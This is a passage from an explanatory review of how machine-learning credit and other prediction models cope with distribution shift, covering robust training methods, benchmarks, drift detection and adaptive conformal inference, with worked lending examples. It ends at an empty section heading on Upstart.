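Newer studies have begun to show where more varied training data improves performance and where it reduces it. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tested driving models in combinations of conditions that were missing from their training data. Adding a second training setting raised success in one unfamiliar urban condition from 60.6% to 70.1%, but lowered it in the original setting from 100% to 98.3%. Adding a third setting lowered success in one of the other conditions from 99.1% to 94.1%. The study suggests that fitting a model of limited size to several settings at once requires trade-offs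 between them.

*Opportunities of Self Supervised Learning for GNSS* (2026), a satellite-positioning study, separated two stages of training. The model first learned general patterns from unlabelled signals, then learned to calculate positions from labelled examples. More variety in the unlabelled data helped most when test conditions were slightly unfamiliar. When they were very unfamiliar, it made almost no difference, and variety in the labelled examples helped most. If this result carries over to credit, it is discouraging for lenders, because applications and account records from a downturn arrive quickly, but the labels, meaning which borrowers defaulted, take a year or more.

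*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) offers some theory on when variety should help. It studies a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, that must work out a task from a few examples. The paper proves that training on varied tasks can bring the error close to zero even on a task that had no chance of appearing in training. Varied tasks also speed up training, but only if they share some structure. If the same is true of recessions, training on old ones is useful to the extent that new ones work in a similar way.

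### Mortgage records from an earlier fall in house prices

The subprime mortgage crisis tests this view in credit. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008) asked whether lenders and investors could have foreseen the wave of foreclosures that began in 2007. National data on subprime loans covered mostly years of rising house prices, but Massachusetts property records went back to the early 1990s, when prices there had fallen.

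The researchers found that the data available before the crisis were enough to show that a large fall in house prices would cause a large rise in foreclosures. Models of individual loans predicted a smaller rise than happened. Models that followed a household for as long as it owned a house did better. When an owner refinances, loan records show a debt repaid in full, whereas ownership records show the same household with a new debt.

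They also read what analysts had written at the time. Most analysts understood that falling prices would be disastrous for subprime mortgages, but thought a fall unlikely. In 2005, for example, Lehman Brothers gave a 5% probability to a "meltdown" in which prices fell for three years, and estimated losses of about 17% in that case. At that probability, the meltdown added less than one percentage point to the expected loss, so analysts could describe it accurately and it would still have little effect on the price of a mortgage bond.

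Varied data therefore helped with one of the two things lenders needed to know. Records from Massachusetts could show how borrowers behave when prices fall, but lenders could learn little from a single regional slump about how likely a national one was.

### The scarcity of crises

Danielsson (2025) argues in *AI and financial stability* that there will never be enough data on the events that matter most. The financial system produces terabytes of data a day, but nearly all of it describes ordinary conditions, and crises occur in about one year in 43. If they occurred independently at that rate, 20 years of a bank's records would have a 62% chance of containing none.

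Danielsson's other arguments would apply even to a much longer record. Crises have common causes, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready cash, but each differs in detail, partly because people hopefully prevent the ones they recognise. Nobody can observe how banks, investors and governments will react to severe stress until it happens. Danielsson calls the result "wrong way risk", meaning that AI has the least information about the situations in which people most need it.

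Pooling data across countries would produce more examples, much as weather models may learn about strong cyclones from other ocean basins. This should help with the common causes, but less with government reactions, since a bank rescue in one country is weak evidence of what another government will do.

The argument is also stronger for some predictions than for others. A model that predicts runs on the banking system has very few examples to learn from. A model that predicts whether consumers will repay their loans has many more, because some borrowers lose their jobs every year and some towns have high unemployment while the country as a whole is doing well. The model can learn a good deal from these cases about how people repay under strain, but not how they repay when the strain is everywhere and a borrower who loses one job cannot find another.

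### Simulating what has not happened

Another reply to the shortage of data is to simulate rare events. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, developed a method for heat waves so rare that an ordinary simulation would have to run for many thousands of years to produce one. It combines PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model, with an AI emulator, which is a fast learned imitation of it. For a week-long heat wave in France, the method works as follows:

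1. The researchers train the emulator on 100 simulated years from the climate model.
2. They start 400 runs of the climate model on 2 July, with tiny differences between them. The aim is to find runs that will be extremely hot in the week from 1 August.
3. Every five days, they pause the runs. The emulator makes 100 quick forecasts from the current state of each run, and the average temperature forecast for the target week becomes the run's score.
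4. At the later pauses, the algorithm copies runs with high scores and ends runs with low scores, keeping the total at 400. It disturbs the copies slightly so that they develop differently.
5. The algorithm gives every run a weight that corrects for the copying.

The weights make it possible to calculate a probability from runs that the algorithm has deliberately pushed towards heat:

probability of the heat wave = total weight of the runs in which it occurs ÷ 400

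Suppose the algorithm turns one promising run into four at each of three pauses. Each final copy then has a weight of 1/64. If the heat wave occurs in only one of them, its estimated probability is 1 in 25,600, even though the researchers never had more than 400 runs going at once.

Lancelin and colleagues checked the method against 50,000 ordinary runs. It gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while frequencies from 400 ordinary runs were reliable only up to about once in 50 years. The emulator by itself gave wrong frequencies even for heat waves expected every decade or so, but it could still identify which runs were likely to become hot. Like the LendingClub models, it was better at ranking than at calibration, and the method needs only its ranking.

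The probabilities are correct for the climate model but may not be correct for France. The researchers did not test how well the model's rare heat waves match real ones, and they kept its climate constant.

Other methods produce examples of extremes without estimating how likely they are. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting weather in a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which struck Canada in 2022, until the storm turned towards the US east coast. The simulated storm resembled Hurricane Sandy but was more intense. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything close to it. Such a storm could be useful for emergency planning or as training data, but an insurer could not use it to set a premium.

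A lender has a harder problem than a weather researcher because no equations describe borrowers as well as physics describes the atmosphere. The lender can generate a million imaginary loans at 10% unemployment, but first it has to choose a value for b. A model trained on those loans will learn the chosen value, and the loans add no evidence about whether that value is right.

Simulation can still help the lender work out the consequences of relationships it has already measured, such as what happens when unemployment rises and house prices fall together. The lender can also simulate the same recession with every plausible value of b and see which lending decisions would cause heavy losses in the worst case.

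## The view that robustness must be built into training

A lender that has collected records from a recession, or simulated one, still has to decide how much those records should count. Ordinary training weights them by frequency, so a few bad years have little influence on the model. People who want robustness built into training think it is a mistake to minimise average error. They change what training minimises, or restrict the relationships a model may use, so that rare conditions can affect the result.

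A choice between two lending policies shows what this involves. For every 100 lent, a lenient policy earns 3 in a good year and loses 10 in a bad one. A strict policy earns 1 in a good year and loses 1 in a bad one. If p is the share of bad years, the average yearly profits are

lenient: 3 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 3 − 13p

strict: 1 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 1 − 2p

| Share of bad years | Lenient | Strict |
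|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 2.35 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 25% | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 50% | −3.50 | 0.00 |

The two policies earn the same average profit when 2/11 of years, or about 18%, are bad. A lender that maximises average profit on records with 5% bad years will choose the lenient policy, and will be right if the future resembles the records. A lender that judges each policy by its worst year will prefer the strict one, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. But making no loans loses nothing, so by this standard it would be better still. A worst-case method therefore needs a limit on how bad the worst case can be.

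### Training for the worst case in a set

Distributionally robust optimisation provides such a limit. The developer chooses a set of data distributions around the training data, and the training program looks for the model that does best under the least favourable of them:

minimise, over models, the largest expected loss under any distribution within distance r of the training data

If r is zero, this is ordinary training. In the lending example, distance could be the change in the share of bad years from its past level of 5%. If r is 5 percentage points, the worst case is 10% bad years and the lenient policy is still better. If r is 20 points, the worst case is 25% and the strict policy is better. If the worst case is above 50%, the lender should not lend at all. The best policy depends on r, and the lender's records do not show which value is right.

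One way to measure the distance between two distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one into the other, counting both how much data has to move and how far. It can represent changes in the inputs themselves, such as a small fall in everyone's income. Another approach limits how much weight any one record can receive. If the limit is five times a record's usual weight, the method minimises the average loss over the worst-predicted fifth of the records.

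This second approach can easily become too cautious. The hypothetical lender's original model predicts a 2% risk for salaried borrowers and 10% for the self-employed. With logarithmic loss, which is standard for predicted probabilities, training on the worst-predicted half of the records raises the salaried figure to 5.3% and leaves the self-employed figure at 10%. Training on the worst-predicted fifth gives 18% for both groups, so the model no longer ranks borrowers by risk.

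The largest losses come from borrowers who defaulted, and the program can reduce those losses only by predicting higher risks. The next largest come from self-employed borrowers who repaid, because the model gave them a higher risk than it gave salaried borrowers. Extra weight on them holds their predicted risk down until both groups get the same prediction. Predicting 18% for everyone is the best choice if any fivefold reweighting of the records could occur, including one that makes employment type uninformative, but few lenders would want to prepare for that case.

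The group version uses a narrower set. The developer divides the records into groups, such as regions or years, and the program minimises the loss in whichever group has the highest loss. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) gives a standard example from photographs of celebrities. Most of the blond people are women, so a model trained in the ordinary way associates blond hair with women and does badly on blond men. Group training gives more weight to the blond men because their loss is high.

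It does this by giving each group a weight. The usual algorithm multiplies a group's weight by e^(step size × group loss), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. Suppose bad years start with a weight of 5% and a loss of 0.6, good years have a loss of 0.1, and the step size is 1. After one update, bad years have a weight of 8%. After ten updates, they would have a weight of 89% if the losses stayed the same, but in practice the loss in bad years falls as the model adjusts to them.

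Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* that the protection covers every mixture of the training groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot be higher than the worst group's loss. But the method offers no guarantee for conditions outside those mixtures. If the lender's data contain no bad years, the lenient policy earns 3 in every group and the strict policy earns 1, so even the group method chooses the lenient one.

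Konti and colleagues extended the method to allow for some change within each group. Before calculating a group's loss, the program alters each record to make the model's prediction worse, with a penalty for large alterations. Training on a mild downturn in the data could then prepare the model for a somewhat more severe one.

The developer must then decide how much change to allow, and may have to train many models to compare settings. Shen and colleagues found a way to learn these settings from held-out data during training. This saves a lot of computation, but held-out records from calm years cannot show how much protection a recession would require.

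### Accepting a target loss

Robust satisficing avoids having to choose the size of the shift. The developer instead sets a target, which is the highest expected loss they will accept under the training conditions. The method then finds the model with the smallest k for which, under every possible distribution,

expected loss ≤ target + k × distance from the training data

The number k is called the model's fragility. Larger shifts may cause larger losses, but k limits how fast the loss can grow.

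Suppose the lender can divide its money between the two policies and requires an average profit of at least 1.50 per 100 lent when 5% of years are bad. The least fragile split that meets this requirement puts 41% of the money on lenient terms, because lending less that way would miss the profit target and lending more would increase fragility. Each additional percentage point of bad years then costs about 0.07 per 100 lent, compared with 0.13 under the lenient policy alone and 0.02 under the strict one. In a bad year the lender loses 4.7 per 100 lent, compared with 10 under the lenient policy alone.

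Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compared the two approaches with ordinary training. They derived upper bounds on excess loss, which is how much worse a model does in new conditions than the best possible model would. Each bound includes terms for limited data and other fixed sources of loss.

| Method | Part of the bound due to the shift | Cost of robustness |
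|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | L × distance from the training data to the new conditions | None |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | L × distance from the set to the new conditions | Grows with r |
| Robust satisficing | k × distance from the training data to the new conditions | Grows as the target is relaxed |

L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. Distributionally robust optimisation shortens the distance, and reduces it to zero if the set includes the new conditions. Robust satisficing keeps the whole distance but replaces L with the smaller number k. These are upper bounds, so a method with a lower bound may still do worse in a particular case.

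Li and colleagues found that distributionally robust optimisation is the better choice when the developer knows how large the shift will be but not its direction. Robust satisficing can be better when the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. A lender is closer to the second case, since it knows that defaults rise in a recession but not by how much.

They also simulated a firm that had to order stock before an increase in demand. Robust satisficing cost less when early orders were cheap and the firm had greatly underestimated the increase. Its advantage narrowed as early orders became more expensive, and eventually reversed when the firm had overestimated the increase.

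### Keeping relationships that hold in every environment

Invariant prediction restricts a model to relationships that have held in several different environments, such as regions or periods, because these seem more likely to hold in the next one. Causal relationships are good candidates. Losing a job makes it harder to repay a loan almost anywhere, but a link between default and the branch where someone applied may reflect only who lives nearby.

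Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this idea into a statistical method, invariant causal prediction, in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Collect data from several environments.
2. For every possible subset of the inputs, test whether the link between those inputs and the outcome is the same in all environments.
3. Keep only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

The remaining inputs are direct causes of the outcome if the process that produces the outcome is the same everywhere and certain other conditions hold. Suppose borrowers who have recently lost a job default at 12% in both of a lender's regions, other borrowers default at 2%, and job losses are more common in one region. A model with no inputs fails the test because the overall default rates differ between the regions, but a model that uses job loss passes, so the method keeps that input.

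If job losses are equally common in the two regions, the overall default rates are the same, so even the empty subset passes. No input then appears in every passing subset, and the method keeps none of them. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) report in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that the method often returns an empty or very small set in practice, for example because the environments are too similar. They also point out that training data alone, however much there is, cannot establish that a relationship will hold in a new environment.

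Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies a similar idea to neural networks. In image classification, no single pixel causes a picture to show a cow, so the network learns features from the pixels. Training favours features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. If the environments are identical, any features meet this requirement, and the method becomes ordinary training.

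Both invariant methods may discard useful information. A model that predicts skin cancer only from its causes ignores the patient's symptoms, even if some of them are equally informative in every population.

### Separating the borrower from the economy

Another approach is to build knowledge of how loans behave into the model's structure. A model trained during an expansion can attribute the effect of the economy to borrowers' characteristics. For example, if defaults fell while the lender was recruiting more customers through its app, the model may underestimate app users' risk of default.

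Breeden and Leonova (2023), in *Stabilizing machine learning models with Age-Period-Cohort inputs for scoring and stress testing*, try to prevent this by estimating the economy's effect separately. Age-period-cohort analysis divides a history of defaults into the effects of a loan's age, the calendar date and the date when the lender made the loan. Breeden and Leonova pass the first two to a machine-learning model as fixed amounts, which training cannot alter:

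log-odds of default = effect of loan age + effect of calendar date + borrower's score

The model only has to learn the borrower's score, which accounts for why some borrowers do better or worse than normal for that loan age and date. If a recession raises the date effect by 0.7, everyone's odds of default double, which roughly matches the lender's case (b). The date effect cannot produce the reversal in case (c), because it is the same for every borrower.

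A loan's age equals the current date minus the date it was made, so the data alone cannot show how much each of the three effects contributes to a steady trend. Breeden and Leonova assume that the economy has no trend over the long run. They consider this reasonable for a history with more than one recession, but not for a few years of data. The method therefore still needs a varied history, but only basic default records for the earlier years. A lender could combine ten or more years of these records with two years of detailed borrower data.

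Breeden and Leonova tested the method on about 622,000 US mortgages. Boosted trees and neural networks ranked borrowers less accurately on new loans and in a later period, but their accuracy did not fall when they were given the fixed inputs. However, the economy was fairly benign in both the training and test periods, as they acknowledge, so the test does not show how the method performs in a recession.

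They also used the actual date effect for the later period, whereas a lender would have to forecast it. This should not affect the ranking much, but it greatly affects the predicted probabilities. Both researchers work for Deep Future Analytics, a credit-modelling company. Tan's mortgage study gives the idea some indirect support, since trees trained in a boom made poor use of unemployment and house prices when those were ordinary inputs.

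### DomainBed

Robust methods rarely outperformed carefully implemented ordinary training when researchers compared the two. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a benchmark for image classifiers. It covered seven datasets, each divided into several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. They hid one domain, trained on the others, and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They repeated this for every domain with nine methods and many settings, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

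Every method has settings to choose, such as how strongly to enforce invariance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared several ways of choosing them. The table shows the results when they chose settings using held-out data from the training domains, and when they used data from the hidden domain, which a developer would not normally have.

| Method | All datasets, settings from training domains | All datasets, settings from hidden domain | Coloured digits, settings from training domains | Coloured digits, settings from hidden domain |
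|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group robust training | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

With settings chosen using data from the training domains, the best of the nine methods averaged 67.2%, only 0.2 points above ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had helped invent invariant risk minimisation, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

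Most of the deficit for the two robust methods came from one dataset, DomainNet, where ordinary training scored 41.2%, invariant risk minimisation 35.7% and group robust training 33.7%. Without DomainNet, the averages are 71.3%, 71.1% and 70.9% respectively. This suggests that the robust methods usually made little difference and occasionally lowered scores substantially.

The main exception is the coloured digits, handwritten numerals whose colour is a misleading clue because its link to the label changes from one domain to another. Invariant risk minimisation led by almost 12 points there, but only when the researchers chose its settings using the hidden domain. The method can solve the kind of problem it was designed for, but the researchers could not identify the right settings from the training domains alone. A lender with no recession data would have the same difficulty choosing settings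 that work in a recession.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ordinary training did well because they used a larger network, varied the training images artificially and tuned the settings carefully. They do not rule out that other methods could gain from the same improvements. They also question whether the task is realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few.

### TableShift

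Lenders mostly work with tables of numbers and categories, so a test on such data is more relevant to them. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks from health, education, public policy and finance. No method consistently beat standard boosted trees. Across tasks and methods, accuracy on shifted data correlated with accuracy on ordinary data, with a coefficient of 0.81.

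Several robust methods reduced the gap between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data, but mainly by lowering the former, which does not help a user who needs good predictions after the shift. A method can even show effective robustness this way, because the accuracy line predicts a lower score on shifted data when the score on ordinary data is lower.

The benchmark's one lending task was to predict whether borrowers would repay a home-equity credit line. Gardner and colleagues trained models on borrowers in one range of an outside risk estimate and tested them on borrowers in another. The best standard tree model lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy, the second-largest drop of the 15 tasks. Because the training data contained only one domain, the researchers could not apply the methods that compare domains, including invariant risk minimisation and the domain-based group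 method. A lender with homogeneous training data would be unable to use these methods for the same reason.

Accuracy fell more where the overall rate of the outcome had changed more (a correlation of about 0.7). But methods designed for changes in that rate did not close the gap, and often reduced accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data. The tests measured only accuracy, which depends heavily on how common the outcome is, so they do not show whether robust training improved ranking or calibration.

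### Do causal predictors travel better?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested the causal argument more directly on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they picked out the inputs that causally influence the outcome. They trained one set of models on those inputs and another on all available inputs, and compared the two sets in the original domain and in a new one.

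The models with all the inputs were more accurate than the causal models in both domains, on every task. Nastl and Hardt also found that the causal models lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new domain. Special causal learning methods did no better than standard models given the same causal inputs. Algorithms for discovering causes from data either failed to run or selected inputs that worked no better than the ones the researchers had picked.

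Defenders of causal methods reply that these tests did not meet the theory's conditions. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that several of the causal inputs had an unstable link with the outcome, and that Nastl and Hardt had not checked for this before selecting them. Some non-causal inputs had a stable link, so models that used all the inputs did better. On this reading, the assumptions behind causal prediction failed in these datasets, and the results do not show whether causal predictors would generalise better where the assumptions hold.

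This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a lender much. The theory guarantees stability only if the process that produces the outcome stays the same, and a lender cannot check whether it will in a future recession. Job loss causes default, but how often depends on savings, unemployment benefits and how quickly people find new work, all of which may change in a recession.

Kostin and colleagues accept that ordinary training often beats causal methods on realistic tests. They attribute this to the training environments, which usually do not show which inputs are stable, and to the stable inputs, which may predict poorly. They propose using causal knowledge to list candidate models, then choosing between them with a few labelled cases from the new conditions.

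Their procedure trains each candidate on a different set of inputs from the old data. It then fits a new model to half of the new cases and rejects any candidate whose predictions differ too much from the new model's. If no candidates survive, it uses the new model. Otherwise, it combines the surviving candidates using the other half of the new cases, rejects those far from the combination, and repeats this until the list of survivors stops changing.

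For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues proved that the number of new cases needed to pick the best candidate is roughly proportional to

log(number of candidates) ÷ gap in error between the best candidate and the others

A gap twice as large therefore needs half as many cases. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot. If the gap is too small for the number of cases, no method can reliably choose the better candidate.

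The result assumes plenty of old data and a limited change in the inputs. A lender could prepare the candidates before a recession, but it would have to wait for early defaults before choosing between them.

### Rebalancing the training data

A simpler method did well in a more recent comparison, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which studied models trained on text from two sources. For example, one hospital's notes might mention drug abuse more often than another's because of how researchers selected them. A model can then learn to recognise the first hospital's writing style and use it to predict drug abuse, which fails if that hospital later supplies ordinary notes.

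The researchers made the outcome about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and reversed the pattern in the test. They measured accuracy for the worst-predicted group, averaged over three datasets.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57% |
| Group robust training | 57% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 59% |
| Repeating records to balance the data | 64% |
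| Discarding records to balance the data | 65% |

Balancing the data made the outcome equally common in both sources, so the source no longer helped to predict it. This worked better than leaving the misleading pattern in the data and using a training method meant to ignore it. But the developer has to know which pattern is misleading and have examples of every combination of source and outcome. A lender could use balancing to stop a model from relying on which broker sent an application, but not to balance good years against bad years that are missing from the data.

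Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, combined the predictions of several existing models, choosing the weights to minimise fragility. In their tests, the combination consistently outperformed group robust training and invariant risk minimisation on text datasets, including comments and news headlines with natural shifts. The largest gains came under severe shifts.

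The mathematics behind the method covers only label shift, so it is relevant to the lender's case (b) but offers no guarantee in case (c).

### The price in ordinary years

Per 100 lent, the strict lending policy earns 2 less than the lenient one in every good year and saves 9 in every bad one, so it is the better choice only if the lender expects more than one bad year for every four and a half good ones. If 5% of years are bad, the strict policy earns 1.45 less per year on average. In 2005, Lehman Brothers gave a 5% probability to a meltdown in house prices, and a lender using that figure in this example would have chosen the lenient policy.

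The strict policy may still be the better choice if the lender could not survive a bad year. With capital of 6 for every 100 lent, a loss of 10 in the first year would bankrupt it. The average includes profits from later good years, which a bankrupt lender would never earn.

The cost is also visible long before the benefit. In a run of good years, a competitor with the lenient policy earns three times as much on the same lending, and the strict lender has no losses in its own records to justify earning less. Its managers have to decide whether to keep giving up profit for protection that all the recent evidence suggests they do not need.

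## The view that models should detect change and adapt

Supporters of adaptation doubt that anyone can list in advance the changes a model should be ready for. In 2019, a lender could have added loans from the 2008 crisis to its training data, or trained its model to perform well on the worst mix of its past years. Neither step would have prepared it for a pandemic in which businesses closed but defaults fell because governments were sending people money. On this view, the lender should use a model that fits current conditions closely and update it quickly when those conditions change.

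Adaptation could also avoid the cost of being cautious in good years. If 5% of years are bad, a lender that always switched between the lenient and strict policies in time would earn an average of 2.80 a year per 100 lent, compared with 2.35 under the lenient policy alone and 0.90 under the strict one.

A lender that switches a year late does much worse. In a two-year bad spell, it takes the lenient policy's full loss of 10 in the first year and saves 9 in the second by being strict. It then gives up 2 by staying strict through the first good year, so it ends 7 ahead of a lender that never reacted. In a one-year bad spell, it takes the full loss and then gives up 2 in the good year that follows, so it ends 2 behind a lender that never reacted.

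### Drift detection

Drift detection means comparing recent data with the training data and raising an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. The fastest methods look only at the inputs, which a lender has as soon as someone applies. A common measure in credit is the population stability index, which adds up the following for every group of borrowers:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

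In the hypothetical lender's case (a), the self-employed share of borrowers rises from 20% to 50%, and the index is 0.42. Lenders often treat anything above 0.25 as a large change, so this would set off an alarm even though the model's predictions are still right. In cases (b) and (c), the mix of borrowers stays the same, so the index is zero, but the predictions are wrong.

Comparing predicted defaults with actual ones gives the right answer in all three cases, but the lender has to wait for the outcomes. In case (a), the model predicts 600 defaults and 600 occur. In case (b), both groups default twice as often as predicted. In case (c), salaried borrowers have 960 defaults instead of the predicted 160, and self-employed borrowers have 160 instead of 200, so the lender can see that the order has reversed.

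### Recalibration and retraining

After detecting a change, the lender can recalibrate the model, adjusting the level of its predictions, or retrain it on newer data. Recalibration corrects case (b) and needs only the new overall default rate. With 1,000 recent outcomes, the lender would know a rate of 3.6% to within about 0.6 percentage points. Case (c) requires retraining, which needs a good estimate for each group. If 200 of those 1,000 borrowers are self-employed, the lender would know a 10% default rate among them only to within about 2 points, and a real model has many more than two groups.

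In *PDx*, Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) tested regular retraining on several loan datasets. They used a champion–challenger system, in which the model in use (the champion) is compared with newly trained ones (the challengers) before each update. They trained some challengers on all the data since a fixed starting date and others on a rolling window, which drops the oldest loans as new ones arrive. The model that did best on the most recent loans with known outcomes became the next champion.

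On LendingClub loans, a tree-based model left unchanged had an AUC of 0.679 in its twelfth month of use, compared with 0.701 for the regularly updated system. On loans backed by the US Small Business Administration, the AUC after 12 quarters was 0.889 for the unchanged model and 0.948 for the updated system. Amed and colleagues also found that logistic regression and neural networks deteriorated more than tree-based models, which conflicts with Wang and Perkins's finding that logistic regression eventually overtook the tree-based methods.

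These gains are useful, but neither test period included a severe recession, so they show only that retraining helps with gradual drift. A rolling window may make a model less prepared for a recession. A few years after a recession ends, a lender that trains on the last five years of loans will have dropped every loan from it and will have only homogeneous data from benign conditions. The lender could keep the old loans and give them less weight, but then it would adapt more slowly.

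### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation tries to avoid the wait for outcomes by adjusting a model using only the new inputs. Researchers have developed it mainly for image recognition, where a camera might start producing blurred pictures that nobody has labelled. Many methods adjust the model to make its own predictions more confident. They measure confidence by entropy:

entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all possible answers)

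If a model gives a picture a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 50% chance of showing a dog, its prediction has an entropy of 0.69. If the chances move to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls to 0.33. The method changes only a small part of the network, usually the layers that rescale the numbers passing through it.

When a model adapts, it can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran one such method five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was almost the same each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was only 34.6% accurate, so low entropy did not identify the good runs.

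Shamsi and colleagues treat this as a case of underspecification. To address it, they adapt several copies of the model at once, push them towards different solutions and combine their predictions. This improved accuracy by roughly 1 to 4 percentage points over earlier methods.

Minimising entropy would be a bad idea for the hypothetical lender. Its model predicts risks of 2% and 10%, and the easiest way to make those predictions more confident is to move them towards zero. In a recession, the method would therefore lower the predicted risks while the real ones rose.

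### Adaptive conformal inference

Another approach leaves the model alone and adjusts the uncertainty attached to its predictions. Conformal inference turns a prediction into a range that should contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. In the simplest version, the forecaster collects the model's past errors, finds the size that 90% of them did not exceed, and extends the range by that amount on either side of each new prediction. This works if the new cases resemble the old ones. If conditions change and errors grow, the ranges will be too narrow.

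Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed correcting the ranges after every outcome. The method keeps a number, alpha, which is the share of past errors that the range leaves out. It starts at the target error rate, here 10%, and changes according to a simple rule:

new alpha = old alpha + gamma × (target error − latest error)

The latest error is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. A miss lowers alpha, which widens the next range, and a hit raises alpha slightly. The table shows the same six results with two values of gamma, the step size.

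| Result | Alpha, gamma = 0.005 | Alpha, gamma = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.00% | 10.0% |
| Outside | 9.55% | 5.5% |
| Outside | 9.10% | 1.0% |
| Inside | 9.15% | 1.5% |
| Inside | 9.20% | 2.0% |
| Outside | 8.75% | −2.5% |
| Inside | 8.80% | −2.0% |

With the small step, three misses in six barely widen the range, from covering 90% of past errors to about 91%. With the large step, alpha becomes negative after the third miss. The method then gives an infinitely wide range, which is certain to contain the outcome but is no use to the forecaster.

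Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run error rate approaches the target however the data change. After T outcomes, the difference between the two is at most

(larger of starting alpha and 1 − starting alpha, plus gamma) ÷ (gamma × T)

With a starting alpha of 10% and a gamma of 0.005, this bound is 181 ÷ T. The error rate could still be 18 percentage points from the target after 1,000 outcomes, and 1.8 points away after 10,000. The method usually does better than this worst case. But the guarantee covers only the average, so the misses could still cluster in the worst weeks of a crisis.

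They tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using a standard forecasting model refitted to the previous 1,250 trading days. They illustrated the results with four stocks for which ranges with a fixed alpha had clearly failed. One was Fannie Mae, where the fixed method fell well short of 90% coverage during the 2008 crisis while the adaptive method stayed close to 90%. The adaptive method also performed well on the other eight stocks. However, they measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time, so a few bad weeks would have had little effect on the results.

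### Outcomes that arrive a year late

A stock's volatility is known the next day, and Instacart found out whether a product was on the shelf as soon as a shopper looked for it. Lenders wait much longer to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. Amed and colleagues describe a common definition of default as falling 90 days behind on payments within 12 months of receiving the loan. Under this definition, the newest loans with complete outcomes are a year old. If the lender sets those aside to choose between models, the loans it trains on are older still.

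If a recession starts in January and lasts ten months, the first loans made during it won't have complete outcomes until the following January, after it has ended. Loans made in the months before the recession will show some of its effects sooner, but mixed with the effects of the earlier good months.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyzes how such a delay affects the adaptive method. If a lender makes monthly forecasts that come due after 12 months, the rule splits into 12 sequences, one for each calendar month. January's alpha is updated using the outcome of the previous January's forecast, and so on for the other months, so each sequence's alpha changes once a year. With a gamma of 0.005, two years in which every forecast missed would lower alpha only from 10% to 9.1%. The worst-case gap between the long-run error rate and the target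 also becomes 12 times as large.

A larger step would speed this up. El Halabi and Brandt derived an upper limit on the error at a typical moment, with one part that grows with how much conditions change during the delay and another that grows with the step size, gamma. The best gamma for minimising the total increases with the square root of the expected change. A lender facing a longer delay should therefore usually take bigger steps, even though each one responds to older information.

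They suggest comparing the feedback delay with how long conditions persist. If each month's forecasting error has a correlation of 0.95 with the next month's, errors 12 months apart still have a correlation of 0.54, and year-old feedback is useful. If the monthly correlation is 0.6, it falls to 0.002 after 12 months, and the feedback is almost useless. In simulations, this comparison explained performance well when errors faded steadily, but it explained overall performance less well when conditions switched between distinct regimes, which is closer to how recessions behave.

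Lenders can shorten the wait by using missed payments as an early sign of default. Suppose 12% of borrowers normally miss a payment and 30% of those go on to default, which gives the usual default rate of 3.6%. If the share missing a payment rises to 18%, the lender can raise its estimate to 5.4% within a month or two. But in a recession, people who fall behind may also find it harder to catch up. If 40% of them now default, the true rate is 7.2%, and the lender will learn this only after waiting to see how many default.

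### Upstart and the end of the stimulus

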